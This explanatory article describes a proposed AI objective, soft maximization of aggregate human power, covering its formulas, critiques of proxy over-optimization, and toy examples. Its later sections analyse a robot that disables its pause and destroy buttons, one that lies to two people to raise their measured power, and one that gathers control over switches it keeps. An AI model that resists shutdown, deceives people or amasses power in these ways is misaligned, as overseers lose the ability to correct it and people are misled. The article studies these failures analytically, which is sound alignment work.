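# Soft rather than full maximization of aggregate human power

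## How human power is measured and added up

Soft maximization of aggregate human power is a proposed objective for AI systems. A system with this objective would tend to choose actions that leave people more able to achieve whatever goals they might have, and it would give the most weight to the people least able to do so. The maximization is "soft" because the system chooses at random, with higher probabilities for more empowering actions, whereas an ordinary maximizer always takes the action with the highest score.

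Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, proposed the idea at the end of July 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In August 2026, they rebuilt the mathematics in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* on explicit axioms, meaning conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. They use "the robot" to mean any AI system that acts among people.

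### The older idea: one person's empowerment

Researchers had already considered having a machine increase someone's power. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that any agent could seek instead of a purpose-built goal. They argued that the things that help different agents, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all leave the agent with more options.

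Empowerment measures an agent's options as a channel capacity, a quantity from information theory. It treats the agent's actions as the transmitted message and its later sensor readings as the received one. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the action. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce. An agent with eight actions has 3 bits of empowerment if they lead to eight distinguishable readings, and none if they all lead to the same reading.

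Klyubin and his co-authors had in mind agents that increase their own empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) instead had a robot choose actions that keep a human's empowerment high. They offered this as a workable stand-in for Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Robots cannot reliably identify harm, but they can estimate how much difference a person's actions still make. In one simulation, a laser that cannot hurt the robot bars a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, so a robot that maximizes human empowerment moves there once the person comes near, without knowing where the person wants to go.

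Later work made the calculation practical in larger settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants in Overcooked, a cooperative game, to increase the influence of a simulated human's actions on future states. They also linked empowerment to what people want by proving that it sets a lower bound on the human's average reward. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is long. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models that help people write code.

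All of this concerns one person at a time, but increasing one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens in gridworlds, small simulated worlds laid out on a grid. Each contained a user, a bystander, boxes that could block the way, and an assistant that could move the boxes. The assistant learned to serve only the user, in the main set-up by maximizing the user's empowerment. In 27 to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

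These are toy environments, and the bystander in them never adapts to the assistant. The researchers also did not study an objective that combines the two people's empowerment, so the experiment is evidence of a problem but leaves open how well adding up their empowerment would fix it. The experiment does show that the problem can arise without malice or unusual circumstances, in a setting as simple as a narrow corridor with a box.

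Heitzig and Potham depart from this tradition in two ways. They measure a person's power by the goals the person can attain, given how people actually behave, and they add up that power across everyone.

### From goals to bits

Their measure is a chain of four quantities, each an aggregate of the one before it. The 2025 paper has much the same chain under other symbols (V, W, U_r and V_r); the 2026 symbols are these:

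| Quantity | Formula | What larger parameter values favour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-attainment capability, C | 1 if the goal holds; otherwise γ_h × the expected C one step later | γ_h: goals that take longer to reach |
| Individual power, I | log2 of the sum over goals of C^ζ | ζ: goals within reliable reach |
| Aggregate power, P | −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI) | ξ: people with the least power |
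| Long-term power, L | −log2 of the expected value of (the discounted sum over time of 2^(−ηP))^ρ | γ_r (the discount factor in the sum): later power; η: even power over time; ρ: less uncertainty |

The calculation starts from the robot's world model, which describes the possible states of the world, the actions open to the robot and to each person, and the likely consequences of those actions. The model also includes how people would act if they had a given goal. A goal is the set of states in which the person's wish has come true.

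Goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 when the goal already holds. Otherwise it equals the person's expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ_h between 0 and 1. If the world model reaches a final state and the goal does not hold, C is 0. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ_h = 0.9, a goal that takes two steps and succeeds half the time has a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. This part of the measure rewards a robot for making goals more likely to be attained, and sooner. Heitzig and Potham say that their axioms permit other formulas here and that they chose the simplest.

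Individual power, I, combines one person's capabilities over all possible goals into a number of bits:

I = log2 (sum over goals of C^ζ)

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain, and no others, has log2 k bits of power. Two goals give 1 bit and eight give 3, and each further bit doubles the effective number of goals. This step rewards breadth of choice. It also rewards reliability, because the exponent ζ is greater than 1 and so shrinks small capabilities more than large ones.

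The 2025 paper illustrates the point with coin tosses. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. If ζ were 1, the second person's four outcomes, each with a probability of one half, would add up to 2, just like the first person's two certain outcomes, and both people would have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, each of the four outcomes counts as a quarter, so they add up to 1 and the person with the coin tosses has 0 bits.

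Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log2 k bits of power. They think a person who faces the same k outcomes as a lottery they cannot influence should be equally far below zero, at −log2 k, and only ζ = 2 gives that result. This argument is more about the tidiness of the scale than about how much people mind unreliability, so a designer could reasonably pick another value. The argument also considers only goals about final outcomes. In the full 2026 framework, at least one possible goal always holds already, so individual power cannot fall below zero.

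Unlike channel capacity, individual power takes a person's mistakes into account. Suppose a person has two levers that reliably produce two different outcomes, but pulls the wrong one one time in ten. Channel capacity is still 1 bit, since it depends only on what the levers can do. Individual power, with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, is log2 (0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits (own calculation). A robot could raise that figure by labelling the levers, but an objective based on channel capacity would give it no reason to. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never less than channel capacity for a perfectly rational person facing a single choice, with ζ = 1, but this is not guaranteed when people make mistakes.

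### Adding people together

Aggregate power, P, combines everyone's individual power at one moment:

P = −log2 (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The parameter ξ sets the degree of inequality aversion. When ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals to a sum, and a smaller sum means higher aggregate power. People with few goals account for most of the sum because those with many add almost nothing to it.

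Say that person A has 3 bits, or eight goals, and person B has 1 bit, or two goals. Then

P = −log2 (1/8 + 1/2) = −log2 (0.625) ≈ 0.68.

Now move one bit from A to B, so that each has 2 bits:

P = −log2 (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.

The transfer has raised aggregate power by about a third of a bit, although the two people's combined number of goals has fallen from ten to eight. The robot could not have raised aggregate power as much by helping A. However many goals A gains, B's contribution of one half stays in the sum, so P stays below 1. In general, P can never exceed ξ times the least powerful person's individual power.

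Heitzig and Potham chose this strong tilt because their chief worry is that AI systems will disempower people, and they want the most powerful to carry vanishing weight. Two of their axioms reflect this concern. Under the first, transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the aggregate, as long as the transfer does not reverse their order. Under the second, some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another who is equally powerful. Combined with their other axioms for this step, either one implies the formula above for some positive ξ.

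A person who loses their last bit of power goes from two attainable goals to one and no longer has a choice. With ξ = 1, no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for that loss. Suppose A and B have 1 bit each. Their contributions sum to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes B's bit, B's contribution rises to 1. A's contribution shrinks towards zero as A gains power but never reaches it, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0. The same holds if A starts with more than 1 bit, because A's contribution is then smaller and has less room to shrink. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for this reason, and they relate it to the idea of minimal individual rights in welfare theory.

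With ξ = 1, a person's last bit of power is protected against gains to one other person, but gains to two others can outweigh it. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them loses that bit and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25. P therefore rises from about −0.58 to −0.32 (own calculation), and a robot that goes by P would accept the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that a last bit is safe against any gains to k others who have 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so ξ = 2 covers three others and ξ = 3 covers seven. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33 (own calculation), and P would then depend almost entirely on the power of the worst-off person.

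Losses are much easier to offset when people have more options. With ξ = 1, if a person has a large number k of options and loses one, two extra options for someone else who has k will compensate, or five extra options for someone who has 2k. The formula is severe mainly about losses to people who are close to having no choice at all. Heitzig and Potham concede that their level of inequality aversion might seem extreme, but a reader could also object that it is too weak, because a modest ξ guarantees an individual rather little in a population of any size.

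### Time and uncertainty

The quantities so far describe a single moment. A robot guided only by present power could empower people today but leave them with far less power next year, so long-term power, L, combines aggregate power over all future moments and over the different ways events may turn out.

The sum over time works like the sum over people, and it favors steady power over power that fluctuates. Each future moment contributes 2^(−ηP), discounted by the factor γ_r for every step of delay. A larger sum is worse, and moments when people have little power add the most to it. With η = 1 and almost no discounting, two moments at P = 1 contribute about 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. One moment at P = 0 followed by one at P = 2 contributes about 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which is worse even though the total number of bits is the same.

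The last parameter, ρ, does the same for chance. Suppose ρ = 1 and an action is equally likely to lead to a future worth 0 bits or one worth 4 bits. The average is 2 bits, but L is −log2 (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/16), or about 0.91. With a 50% chance of the 0-bit future, L stays below 1 however good the other future is (own calculations). A robot guided by L will therefore give up much expected power to avoid a bad outcome. Setting ρ = 1 also lets the robot compute L for each state from the values of the states that may follow it.

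Heitzig and Potham show that, for both time and chance, their axioms allow three types of formula: one indifferent to unevenness, one that favours it and one that penalizes it. They choose the third, cautious type because they want the robot to smooth power over time and reduce uncertainty. They acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement.

The protection of a person's last bit is a result about P, which covers a single moment, and adding up over time weakens it. Suppose two people have 1 bit each at two successive moments, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and almost no discounting. The two moments contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and a lower total means a higher L. If the robot takes one person's last bit at the first moment and thereby brings both people to 3 bits at the second, the total falls to 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so L is higher (own calculation). By this measure, enough later power can outweigh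 a person's temporary loss of all choice.

The formulas also add up contributions from people and from moments without dividing by how many there are. Two people with 2 bits each give P = 1 when ξ = 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers P to about 0.42 (own calculation), although nobody has lost any power. Similarly, every further moment of finite power lowers L. Comparisons are therefore straightforward only between futures that contain the same people and last equally long. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to raise difficulties in very large settings, and this is one place where they would arise.

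To compare actions, the robot averages 2^(−L) over the states that each action may lead to. This average is the action's disempowerment score, c. Lower is better, and halving the score equals a gain of one bit. An action that is certain to lead to a state with L = 2 scores 0.25, while an action with equal odds of L = 0 and L = 4 scores about 0.53.

Full maximization means always taking the action with the highest estimated long-term power. Soft maximization means choosing at random, with higher probability for actions with higher estimated power. A parameter β_r, the degree of maximization, sets how strongly the probabilities favor those actions. Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximization because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

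### Why the robot does not learn anyone's goals

Nothing in the chain refers to what a person wants. Individual power is measured over all the goals someone might have, and the robot in Heitzig and Potham's framework neither knows a person's actual goals nor forms beliefs about them. This sets the proposal apart from assistance games, in which an AI system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it from interaction. Heitzig and Potham doubt that such learning is reliable, because people's goals change, behaviour is compatible with many different goals, and predictions of what someone wants remain uncertain. If a robot preserves people's ability to attain many goals, a wrong guess about one of them does less harm.

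The robot still needs some model of human psychology to predict what a person would do if they had a certain goal, accounting for their mistakes, their habits and the social norms they follow. If the model makes people seem more capable than they are, C will be too high and the robot will overestimate their power.

A small experiment from 2025 suggests that a robot guided by this measure can help a person without knowing their goal. Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and one simulated human in a gridworld where a locked door stood between the human and a target square. The robot did not know the target and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Opening the door let the human reach a new region, which increased the human's measured power whichever square was the target. The test used only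 a handful of cells and one simulated human, so it does not show how the measure weighs people against each other.

If the robot does not guess goals, someone has to supply the list of possible ones. Suppose the designers split each of A's goals into two variants, such as tea in a red mug and tea in a blue one, and A can attain both whenever A could attain the original. A's individual power goes up by exactly 1 bit, though A's life is no different. A now looks less in need, so the robot will shift its efforts towards others. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list could distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation. One remedy they discuss is to drop the separate list and count every possible state of the world as a goal. The bits then depend on how finely the world model divides the world into states, which someone also has to decide.

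## Why fully maximizing an imperfect measure can backfire

Heitzig and Potham worry that full maximization could push the aspects of power that their formula misses into a very bad state. They also worry that errors in the robot's world model may make an action look empowering when it is not. In 2025 they added that some randomness lets the robot explore and so improve its world model. However, a softer maximizer more often takes actions that are disempowering by their measure. They therefore treat the degree of maximization, β_r, as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake.

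More data can improve a world model, but it cannot restore an aspect of power that the formula leaves out.

### Power that the formula leaves out

The measure may miss the power that people hold jointly. Goal-attainment capability describes what one person can bring about while everyone else acts on an average of their possible goals. Suppose 101 people are about to vote on whether to keep or repeal a rule. For each person, the measure treats the other 100 votes as coin tosses, so the side that person backs wins with a probability of about 0.54. If the robot commits to repealing the rule, repeal becomes certain and keeping the rule becomes impossible. With ζ = 2, almost no discounting, and the present undecided state counted as a third possible goal, each person has about 0.66 bits of measured power if there is a vote and 1 bit if the robot decides (own calculation).

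The measure scores the robot's decision higher than a vote because the robot's decision is predictable, even though the group has lost all influence over the outcome. With three voters the vote scores higher, but with five it already scores lower. Heitzig and Potham's main formula counts only what individuals can attain, but they mention an alternative that would also count what groups can attain together.

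A kind of power that the measure leaves out doesn't necessarily shrink. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which both of Heitzig and Potham's papers cite on this point, shows when it will. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point a robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum. The person gives the robot a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, which rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

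If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Pick any level of well-being, however low. Full optimization will eventually bring the person down to that level or below if two things are true:

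- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The theorem also works in reverse, so if the first condition fails, a robot can optimize at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a fairly ordinary case, where the attributes contribute separately to well-being and each yields less and less benefit per unit of resources as it grows.

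Their own illustration is a recommender system whose proxy includes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but ignores the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The same arithmetic can describe power. Let people's real power be the sum of their personal options, which the robot measures, and their influence over collective rules, which it does not. Both take up time, attention and institutional effort, so let the squares of the two numbers add up to at most 100 (own calculation):

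| Personal options (measured) | Influence over rules (unmeasured) | Real power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot's measure rises with each row of the table. Real power also rises at first, but it peaks when the two kinds of power are equal and ends below its starting point. The last steps lose the most real power for each unit gained in the measure. Going from 9.95 to 10 adds 0.05 to people's personal options but removes the last 1.0 of their influence over the rules. Inequality aversion doesn't prevent this, because it compares people only by their measured power.

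The example assumes that the two kinds of power compete, but they can also support each other. If voters can remove officials who confiscate property, then influence over the rules protects personal options, and a far-sighted robot with a good world model has a reason to preserve that influence. The kinds of power most at risk are those that use up resources and contribute little to anything the robot measures. The size of the loss also depends on how far the omitted kind of power can fall. In the table its minimum is zero, and people end up with 10 instead of 11.8, a modest loss. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall very far.

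Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies: having the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, and having people keep revising the proxy as the world changes. They do not consider a robot that chooses at random. Their work supports Heitzig and Potham's worry about full maximization, but it does not show that soft maximization is the answer.

A measure can also go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a criticism by Neth that a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. In one of their models, the world has a finite number of states, and designers can ensure that the robot's values match people's in all but a small share of them. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrongly scored state is enough to allow a catastrophe, in which ever stronger optimization drives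 the expected value for people down to its minimum.

One example is a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. The robot scores three settings exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a robot that maximizes its score chooses the collision. The example proves that such a proxy can pass the designers' check, but gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

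In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that judge only outcomes, as Heitzig and Potham's does, in a world where the vast majority of conceivable outcomes are nearly worthless to people. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes.

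A measure of human power is far from arbitrary, since it contains a model of how people would pursue many different goals. The result may not apply to a measure that contains so much information about people, though it is unclear how much information would be enough.

### Errors that look like good options

Now suppose the formula captures power perfectly and only the robot's estimates are off. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because overestimated options are more likely to have the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are each truly worth 0, and the estimates have normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

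A robot may compare many more options than that. Among 1,000 actions of equal true value, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error on average, and among a million by about 4.9 (own calculations). If that standard deviation is half a bit, a robot with 1,000 actions will overestimate the long-term power that follows from its choice by about 1.6 bits. Its estimate of the disempowerment score will then be about a third of the true score.

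In this example every action is equally good, so the robot's choice does no damage and only its forecast is wrong. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

Choosing the highest-scoring action does harm when bad actions are greatly overestimated. Suppose a world model scores actions correctly, except that each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being severely disempowering but scored as the best of all. A robot that picks at random from 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of picking one of these misjudged actions. A robot that fully maximizes picks one whenever the set contains any, which happens 63% of the time (own calculation).

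How the errors are distributed therefore matters more than their average size. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general claim that harder optimization first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme real values.

One partial remedy from statistics is to lower high estimates according to how noisy they are. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) agree that a Bayesian estimate, which combines the raw figure with prior knowledge of what values are typical (a "prior"), removes the predictable disappointment. But the calculation is often infeasible, and the result is reliable only if the prior allows for how the world really works. They single out the case in which strong optimization leads to situations unlike any in which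 the measure used to track the goal. This problem may not show up under weak optimization. They also doubt that a prior can account for the problems with plans that a system has optimized to score well under that same prior.

Errors can also be biased in one direction. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break their approach, because faults in several parts of it could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and so lead to "wishful thinking". They say these faults could lie in how the world model is trained, how finely it divides the world or which possible goals are chosen, but they are most concerned about the model of human behaviour.

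A person with two levers who pulls the wrong lever one time in ten has about 0.70 bits of power. If the robot's model puts the error rate at one in a hundred, the person's measured power rises to 0.97 bits (own calculation). Labelling the levers could produce that gain by reducing the person's errors, but so could a model that underestimates them. If the robot's training rewarded high measured power and adjusted the model of human behaviour at the same time, the formula could not distinguish a real gain in power from an error in the model.

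### What a guarantee within the model is worth

Heitzig, one of the two researchers who advise against full maximization, has also presented a serious argument for it. The abstract for Heitzig's seminar on the 2025 paper states that an agent that fully maximized the metric would by design be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model and to the metric's definition of power. A soft maximizer lacks that guarantee because it sometimes takes actions that are disempowering according to its own world model. The abstract still recommends only soft maximization. The 2025 paper lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the behaviours to expect, but the similar list in the 2026 paper omits it.

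Even within the model, full maximization guarantees only that no other available action has a higher estimated long-term power. If every available action lowers long-term power, the robot will lower it too. Heitzig and Potham note that a rule against any decrease might be impossible to satisfy. Because the measure is an aggregate, it can also rise while one person loses their last bit of power.

Outside the model, the result of full maximization depends on the size of the errors. If every estimate of long-term power is within half a bit of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 1 bit worse than the best one available (own calculation). A designer who could establish such a limit would have much less reason to worry about model error. But the limit has to hold for every action, including those nobody has tried. High average accuracy is not enough, as the example with the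 flawed actions shows.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why such a limit is hard to obtain. A robot is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world. Many mathematical guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. When that assumption fails, the learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and it may misidentify what causes what.

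The guarantee also depends on how power is defined, so an accurate world model is not enough. In the example of the vote, the group still loses its say even if the robot is right about every probability.

### The argument that empowerment is a safe target

Some supporters of empowerment as an objective argue that strongly optimizing it is less dangerous than strongly optimizing other objectives, because people will usually need health, knowledge, wealth and influence to get whatever they want in the long run. In their view, plans that empower people should therefore look much like plans that serve their actual values, increasingly so over longer planning horizons. These supporters concede that pleasure today can conflict with having more options tomorrow, and they would add learned human values to cover the short term.

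Even if the claim is right and empowerment is a good goal, any particular formula may measure it poorly. Heitzig and Potham favour soft maximization because of the gap between the formula and real power. A robot that maximizes estimated power will favour actions whose effect on power it overestimates, no matter how much people need power.

One of the critics' examples shows how wide that gap can be. A person sits at a keyboard connected to a box that encrypts every keystroke and lets the result determine the fate of the universe. Each keystroke makes an enormous difference, so empowerment, measured as channel capacity, is very high, but the person cannot steer the outcome towards anything they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better because it depends on whether someone with a given goal would attain it, and here they would do so only by luck.

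Critics also dispute that people want maximum empowerment, because people often give up power on purpose. A tourist who takes a submarine to the bottom of the ocean has few options while down there, and so does a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree. Du and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in 2020 work that Heitzig and Potham cite as an early attempt at empowering a human user. They tested an assistant that helped a pilot land a simulated lunar module, and estimated empowerment from how widely the final states vary when actions are random. With too much weight on empowerment, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options.

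Supporters reply that the assistant did help at other settings and that the game is too short to be a fair test. They argue that when fuel is limited and the pilot has years to live after the mission, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land the craft. That is plausible for a lunar module, but good behaviour then depends on choosing the right weight and horizon, so the reply does little to show that empowerment is safe to maximize without restraint.

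## What a robot that fully maximized this measure would do

Heitzig and Potham apply their measure to a series of toy situations, each with one or two people and a few possible actions. The robot knows the rules of each situation exactly, so any failure comes from the measure itself or from how hard the robot pursues it.

### Menus, confirmations, commitments and shares

Suppose the robot can offer someone any number of options, each leading to a different goal. A longer menu contains more goals but also causes more mistakes. In the model, a person who picks the wrong one of two options about 5% of the time picks the right one of 19 only 53% of the time. This person's individual power is highest with 19 options, at 2.40 bits, compared with 2.25 for ten and 2.08 for fifty (own calculations). The robot would therefore stop at 19, while one that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options.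 With ζ = 2, the ideal menu is still always so long that people get what they wanted only slightly more than half the time.

In another situation, a person orders the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order one time in ten. The robot decides in advance how often it will ask for confirmation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's goal-attainment capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice (own calculations). The robot therefore asks only once, since the delay from a second question would lower capability more than the added accuracy would raise it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version of this example, the robot asks twice because their earlier formula left out the delay of the final, successful round. They expect a robot that also counts later power to ask more often, since the person keeps the choice for as long as the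 robot waits.

The robot also makes binding commitments. In the 2025 example, it can perform task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits to a task for each button, a rational person can attain either goal, so the effective number of goals is two. If it performs one task regardless of the buttons, the number is one. If it plans to respond to the buttons but never reveals which does what, the person can only guess. Each goal then has a capability of one half, and with ζ = 2 the effective number of goals is one half, lower than if the robot had ignored the person. The result depends on a model of what people believe about the robot, which channel capacity does not include.

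The robot usually splits resources equally between two people. If there are four units to divide and each gives one bit of power, an equal split results in an aggregate power of 1, while giving everything to one person results in −0.09 (own calculation). But the inequality aversion applies to power rather than resources, so the split depends on how resources turn into power. If power grows with the square of the resource and there is only one unit to share, each person would get only a quarter of a bit from half a unit, so the robot gives the whole unit to one of them.

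### The pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham model whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button, which it can enable or disable. The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it. A working button adds one bit because the person can choose whether to press it whatever else they do, which doubles the number of goals they can attain.

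| State | Person's power |
|---|---|
| Robot active, both buttons disabled | y |
| Robot active, only pause enabled | y + 1 |
| Robot active, both enabled | y + 2 |
| Robot paused, only pause enabled | x + 1 |
| Robot paused, both enabled | x + 2 |
| Robot destroyed | x |

At each step the person wants the robot paused with probability p, and presses the destroy button, if it works, with probability q. The person can undo a pause but not destruction. Let both probabilities be 1%, let γ_r be 0.99, and set ξ, η and ρ to 1. Only the value of the robot's help, y − x, then matters. The table gives long-term power relative to disabling both buttons (own calculations):

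| Value of the robot's help | Only pause enabled | Both enabled | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | +0.99 | −0.17 | Enables pause only |
| 3 bits | +0.90 | −2.04 | Enables pause only |
| 5 bits | +0.61 | −4.01 | Enables pause only |
| 7 bits | −0.17 | −6.00 | Disables both |
| 10 bits | −2.48 | −9.00 | Disables both |

The destroy button scores badly on this measure because destroying the robot also destroys the pause button, which counts as a permanent loss of choice. Even a useless robot, with y = x, would disable the destroy button if the person were likely to press it more than about once in 200 steps (own calculation).

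A pause is temporary, but long-term power gives the greatest weight to the moments when people have the least power. Enabling the pause button beats disabling both buttons only if 2^(y−x) is less than 1 + 1/(γ_r p), where p is the chance of a pause and y−x is the value of the robot's help in bits. With a 1% chance of a pause, the robot's help must be worth less than about 6.7 bits. If it is worth 10 bits, the robot will enable the button only if it would be paused less than about 0.1% of the time, or roughly a minute and a half a day (own calculations).

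Heitzig and Potham reach the more reassuring conclusion that, for most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and enables the pause button, unless the help or the chance of a press is too large. In their numerical example, with 100 bits when the robot is active and 90 when it is not, the robot accepts pauses up to a probability of about 1 in 11. But their proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas their formula for long-term power raises 2 to the power of minus that number. With that formula, the limit in the same example is about 1 in 1,000 (own calculation).

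Ten bits of help amounts to only ten independent yes-or-no choices that the person would otherwise lack, and a highly capable system could plausibly provide far more. As the robot becomes more useful, it has a stronger reason to disable the pause button.

The calculation leaves out the person's reasons for pressing a button. People want an off switch mainly in case the machine is doing something wrong, but in this model the robot is always helpful and a pause is only an interruption. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to the world model a small chance that the robot breaks down, or becomes corrupted and starts to reduce human power, which would partly account for that reason. They propose this to keep people from depending on the robot too much, but it would presumably also make a working off switch more valuable. They have not recalculated the button model with this change.

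Similar arithmetic makes the robot protective of people. In a 2025 example, a robot can give a pill to a person who has 100 attainable goals. Taking the pill causes a permanent coma, which leaves the person only one attainable goal. Having the pill adds a little power, since being in a coma counts as a goal, but a far-sighted robot supplies it only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would welcome that caution with a coma pill, but the same weighting would also lead a robot to withhold the means for other irreversible choices, such as a dangerous expedition, from people who had thought them through.

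### Misleading two people for their own benefit

In a two-person game from the 2025 paper, measured power is highest when the robot deceives both players. Each player has one goal and can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

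Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. Someone who expects cooperation does better by defecting, since 1 is more than 3/4. Both players are fully rational, and the robot can choose what each of them believes about the other. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, aggregate power comes out as follows (own calculations):

| What they believe | What they do | Chances of success | Aggregate power |
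|---|---|---|---|
| One will defect and the other cooperate (true) | One defects, one cooperates | 1 and 1/3 | −3.3 |
| Each expects the other to cooperate (false) | Both defect | 1/6 each | −6.2 |
| Each expects the other to defect (false) | Both cooperate | 3/4 each | −1.8 |

The robot tells each person that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and aggregate power is 1.5 bits higher than with true beliefs. Aggregate power is negative in both cases because nobody has more than one possible goal. Inequality aversion widens the gap, but there would be a gap without it, since the plain sum of the chances also rises, from 4/3 to 3/2.

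The robot could not get this result by telling the truth. If it told each person that the other would cooperate, both would defect, making the statement false. If the robot could offer them an enforceable agreement to cooperate, it could reach the same 3/4 each without deceiving anyone. But the agreement would score no higher on the measure than the lie, so the robot would choose the lie if it were quicker.

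The measure counts people's beliefs only through the actions they cause, so it ignores whether people understand why they attained their goals. Lying can still lower the measure in the long run, because people who discover it may stop trusting the robot and lose a useful source of information. A far-sighted robot would take that into account, but it could avoid the loss either by being honest or by hiding its lies.

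Heitzig and Potham propose to penalize any gap between people's beliefs about each other and the robot's predictions. The penalty would also encourage the robot to share its model of human behaviour. The protection depends on the size of the penalty, because a large enough gain in power would still outweigh it.

### Power the robot gains along the way

The measure counts only human power, so a robot may gain a great deal of power itself while it helps. The 2025 paper shows this with a row of boxes full of switches, each controlling one independent aspect of the world. In each box, the person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and operate the ones it keeps, but it cannot talk. The person can operate only the switches the robot has handed over.

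A maximizing robot opens a box, gives the person the readable switches and moves on to the next box. It keeps the unreadable switches because the person could not use them, and handing them over would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, after five boxes the person controls 20 aspects of the world and the robot controls 30.

In this version the robot leaves its own switches alone. In a variant, the next box becomes available only after the robot has toggled every switch it kept, so it toggles them all, changing 30 aspects of the world without knowing how the person would like them to be. Measured power does not fall, because each flip makes one possible goal stop holding and the opposite goal start holding, so the number of goals stays the same. An objective that doesn't take into account what people want scores a world they like the same as its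 opposite, unless one of them leaves people with more options.

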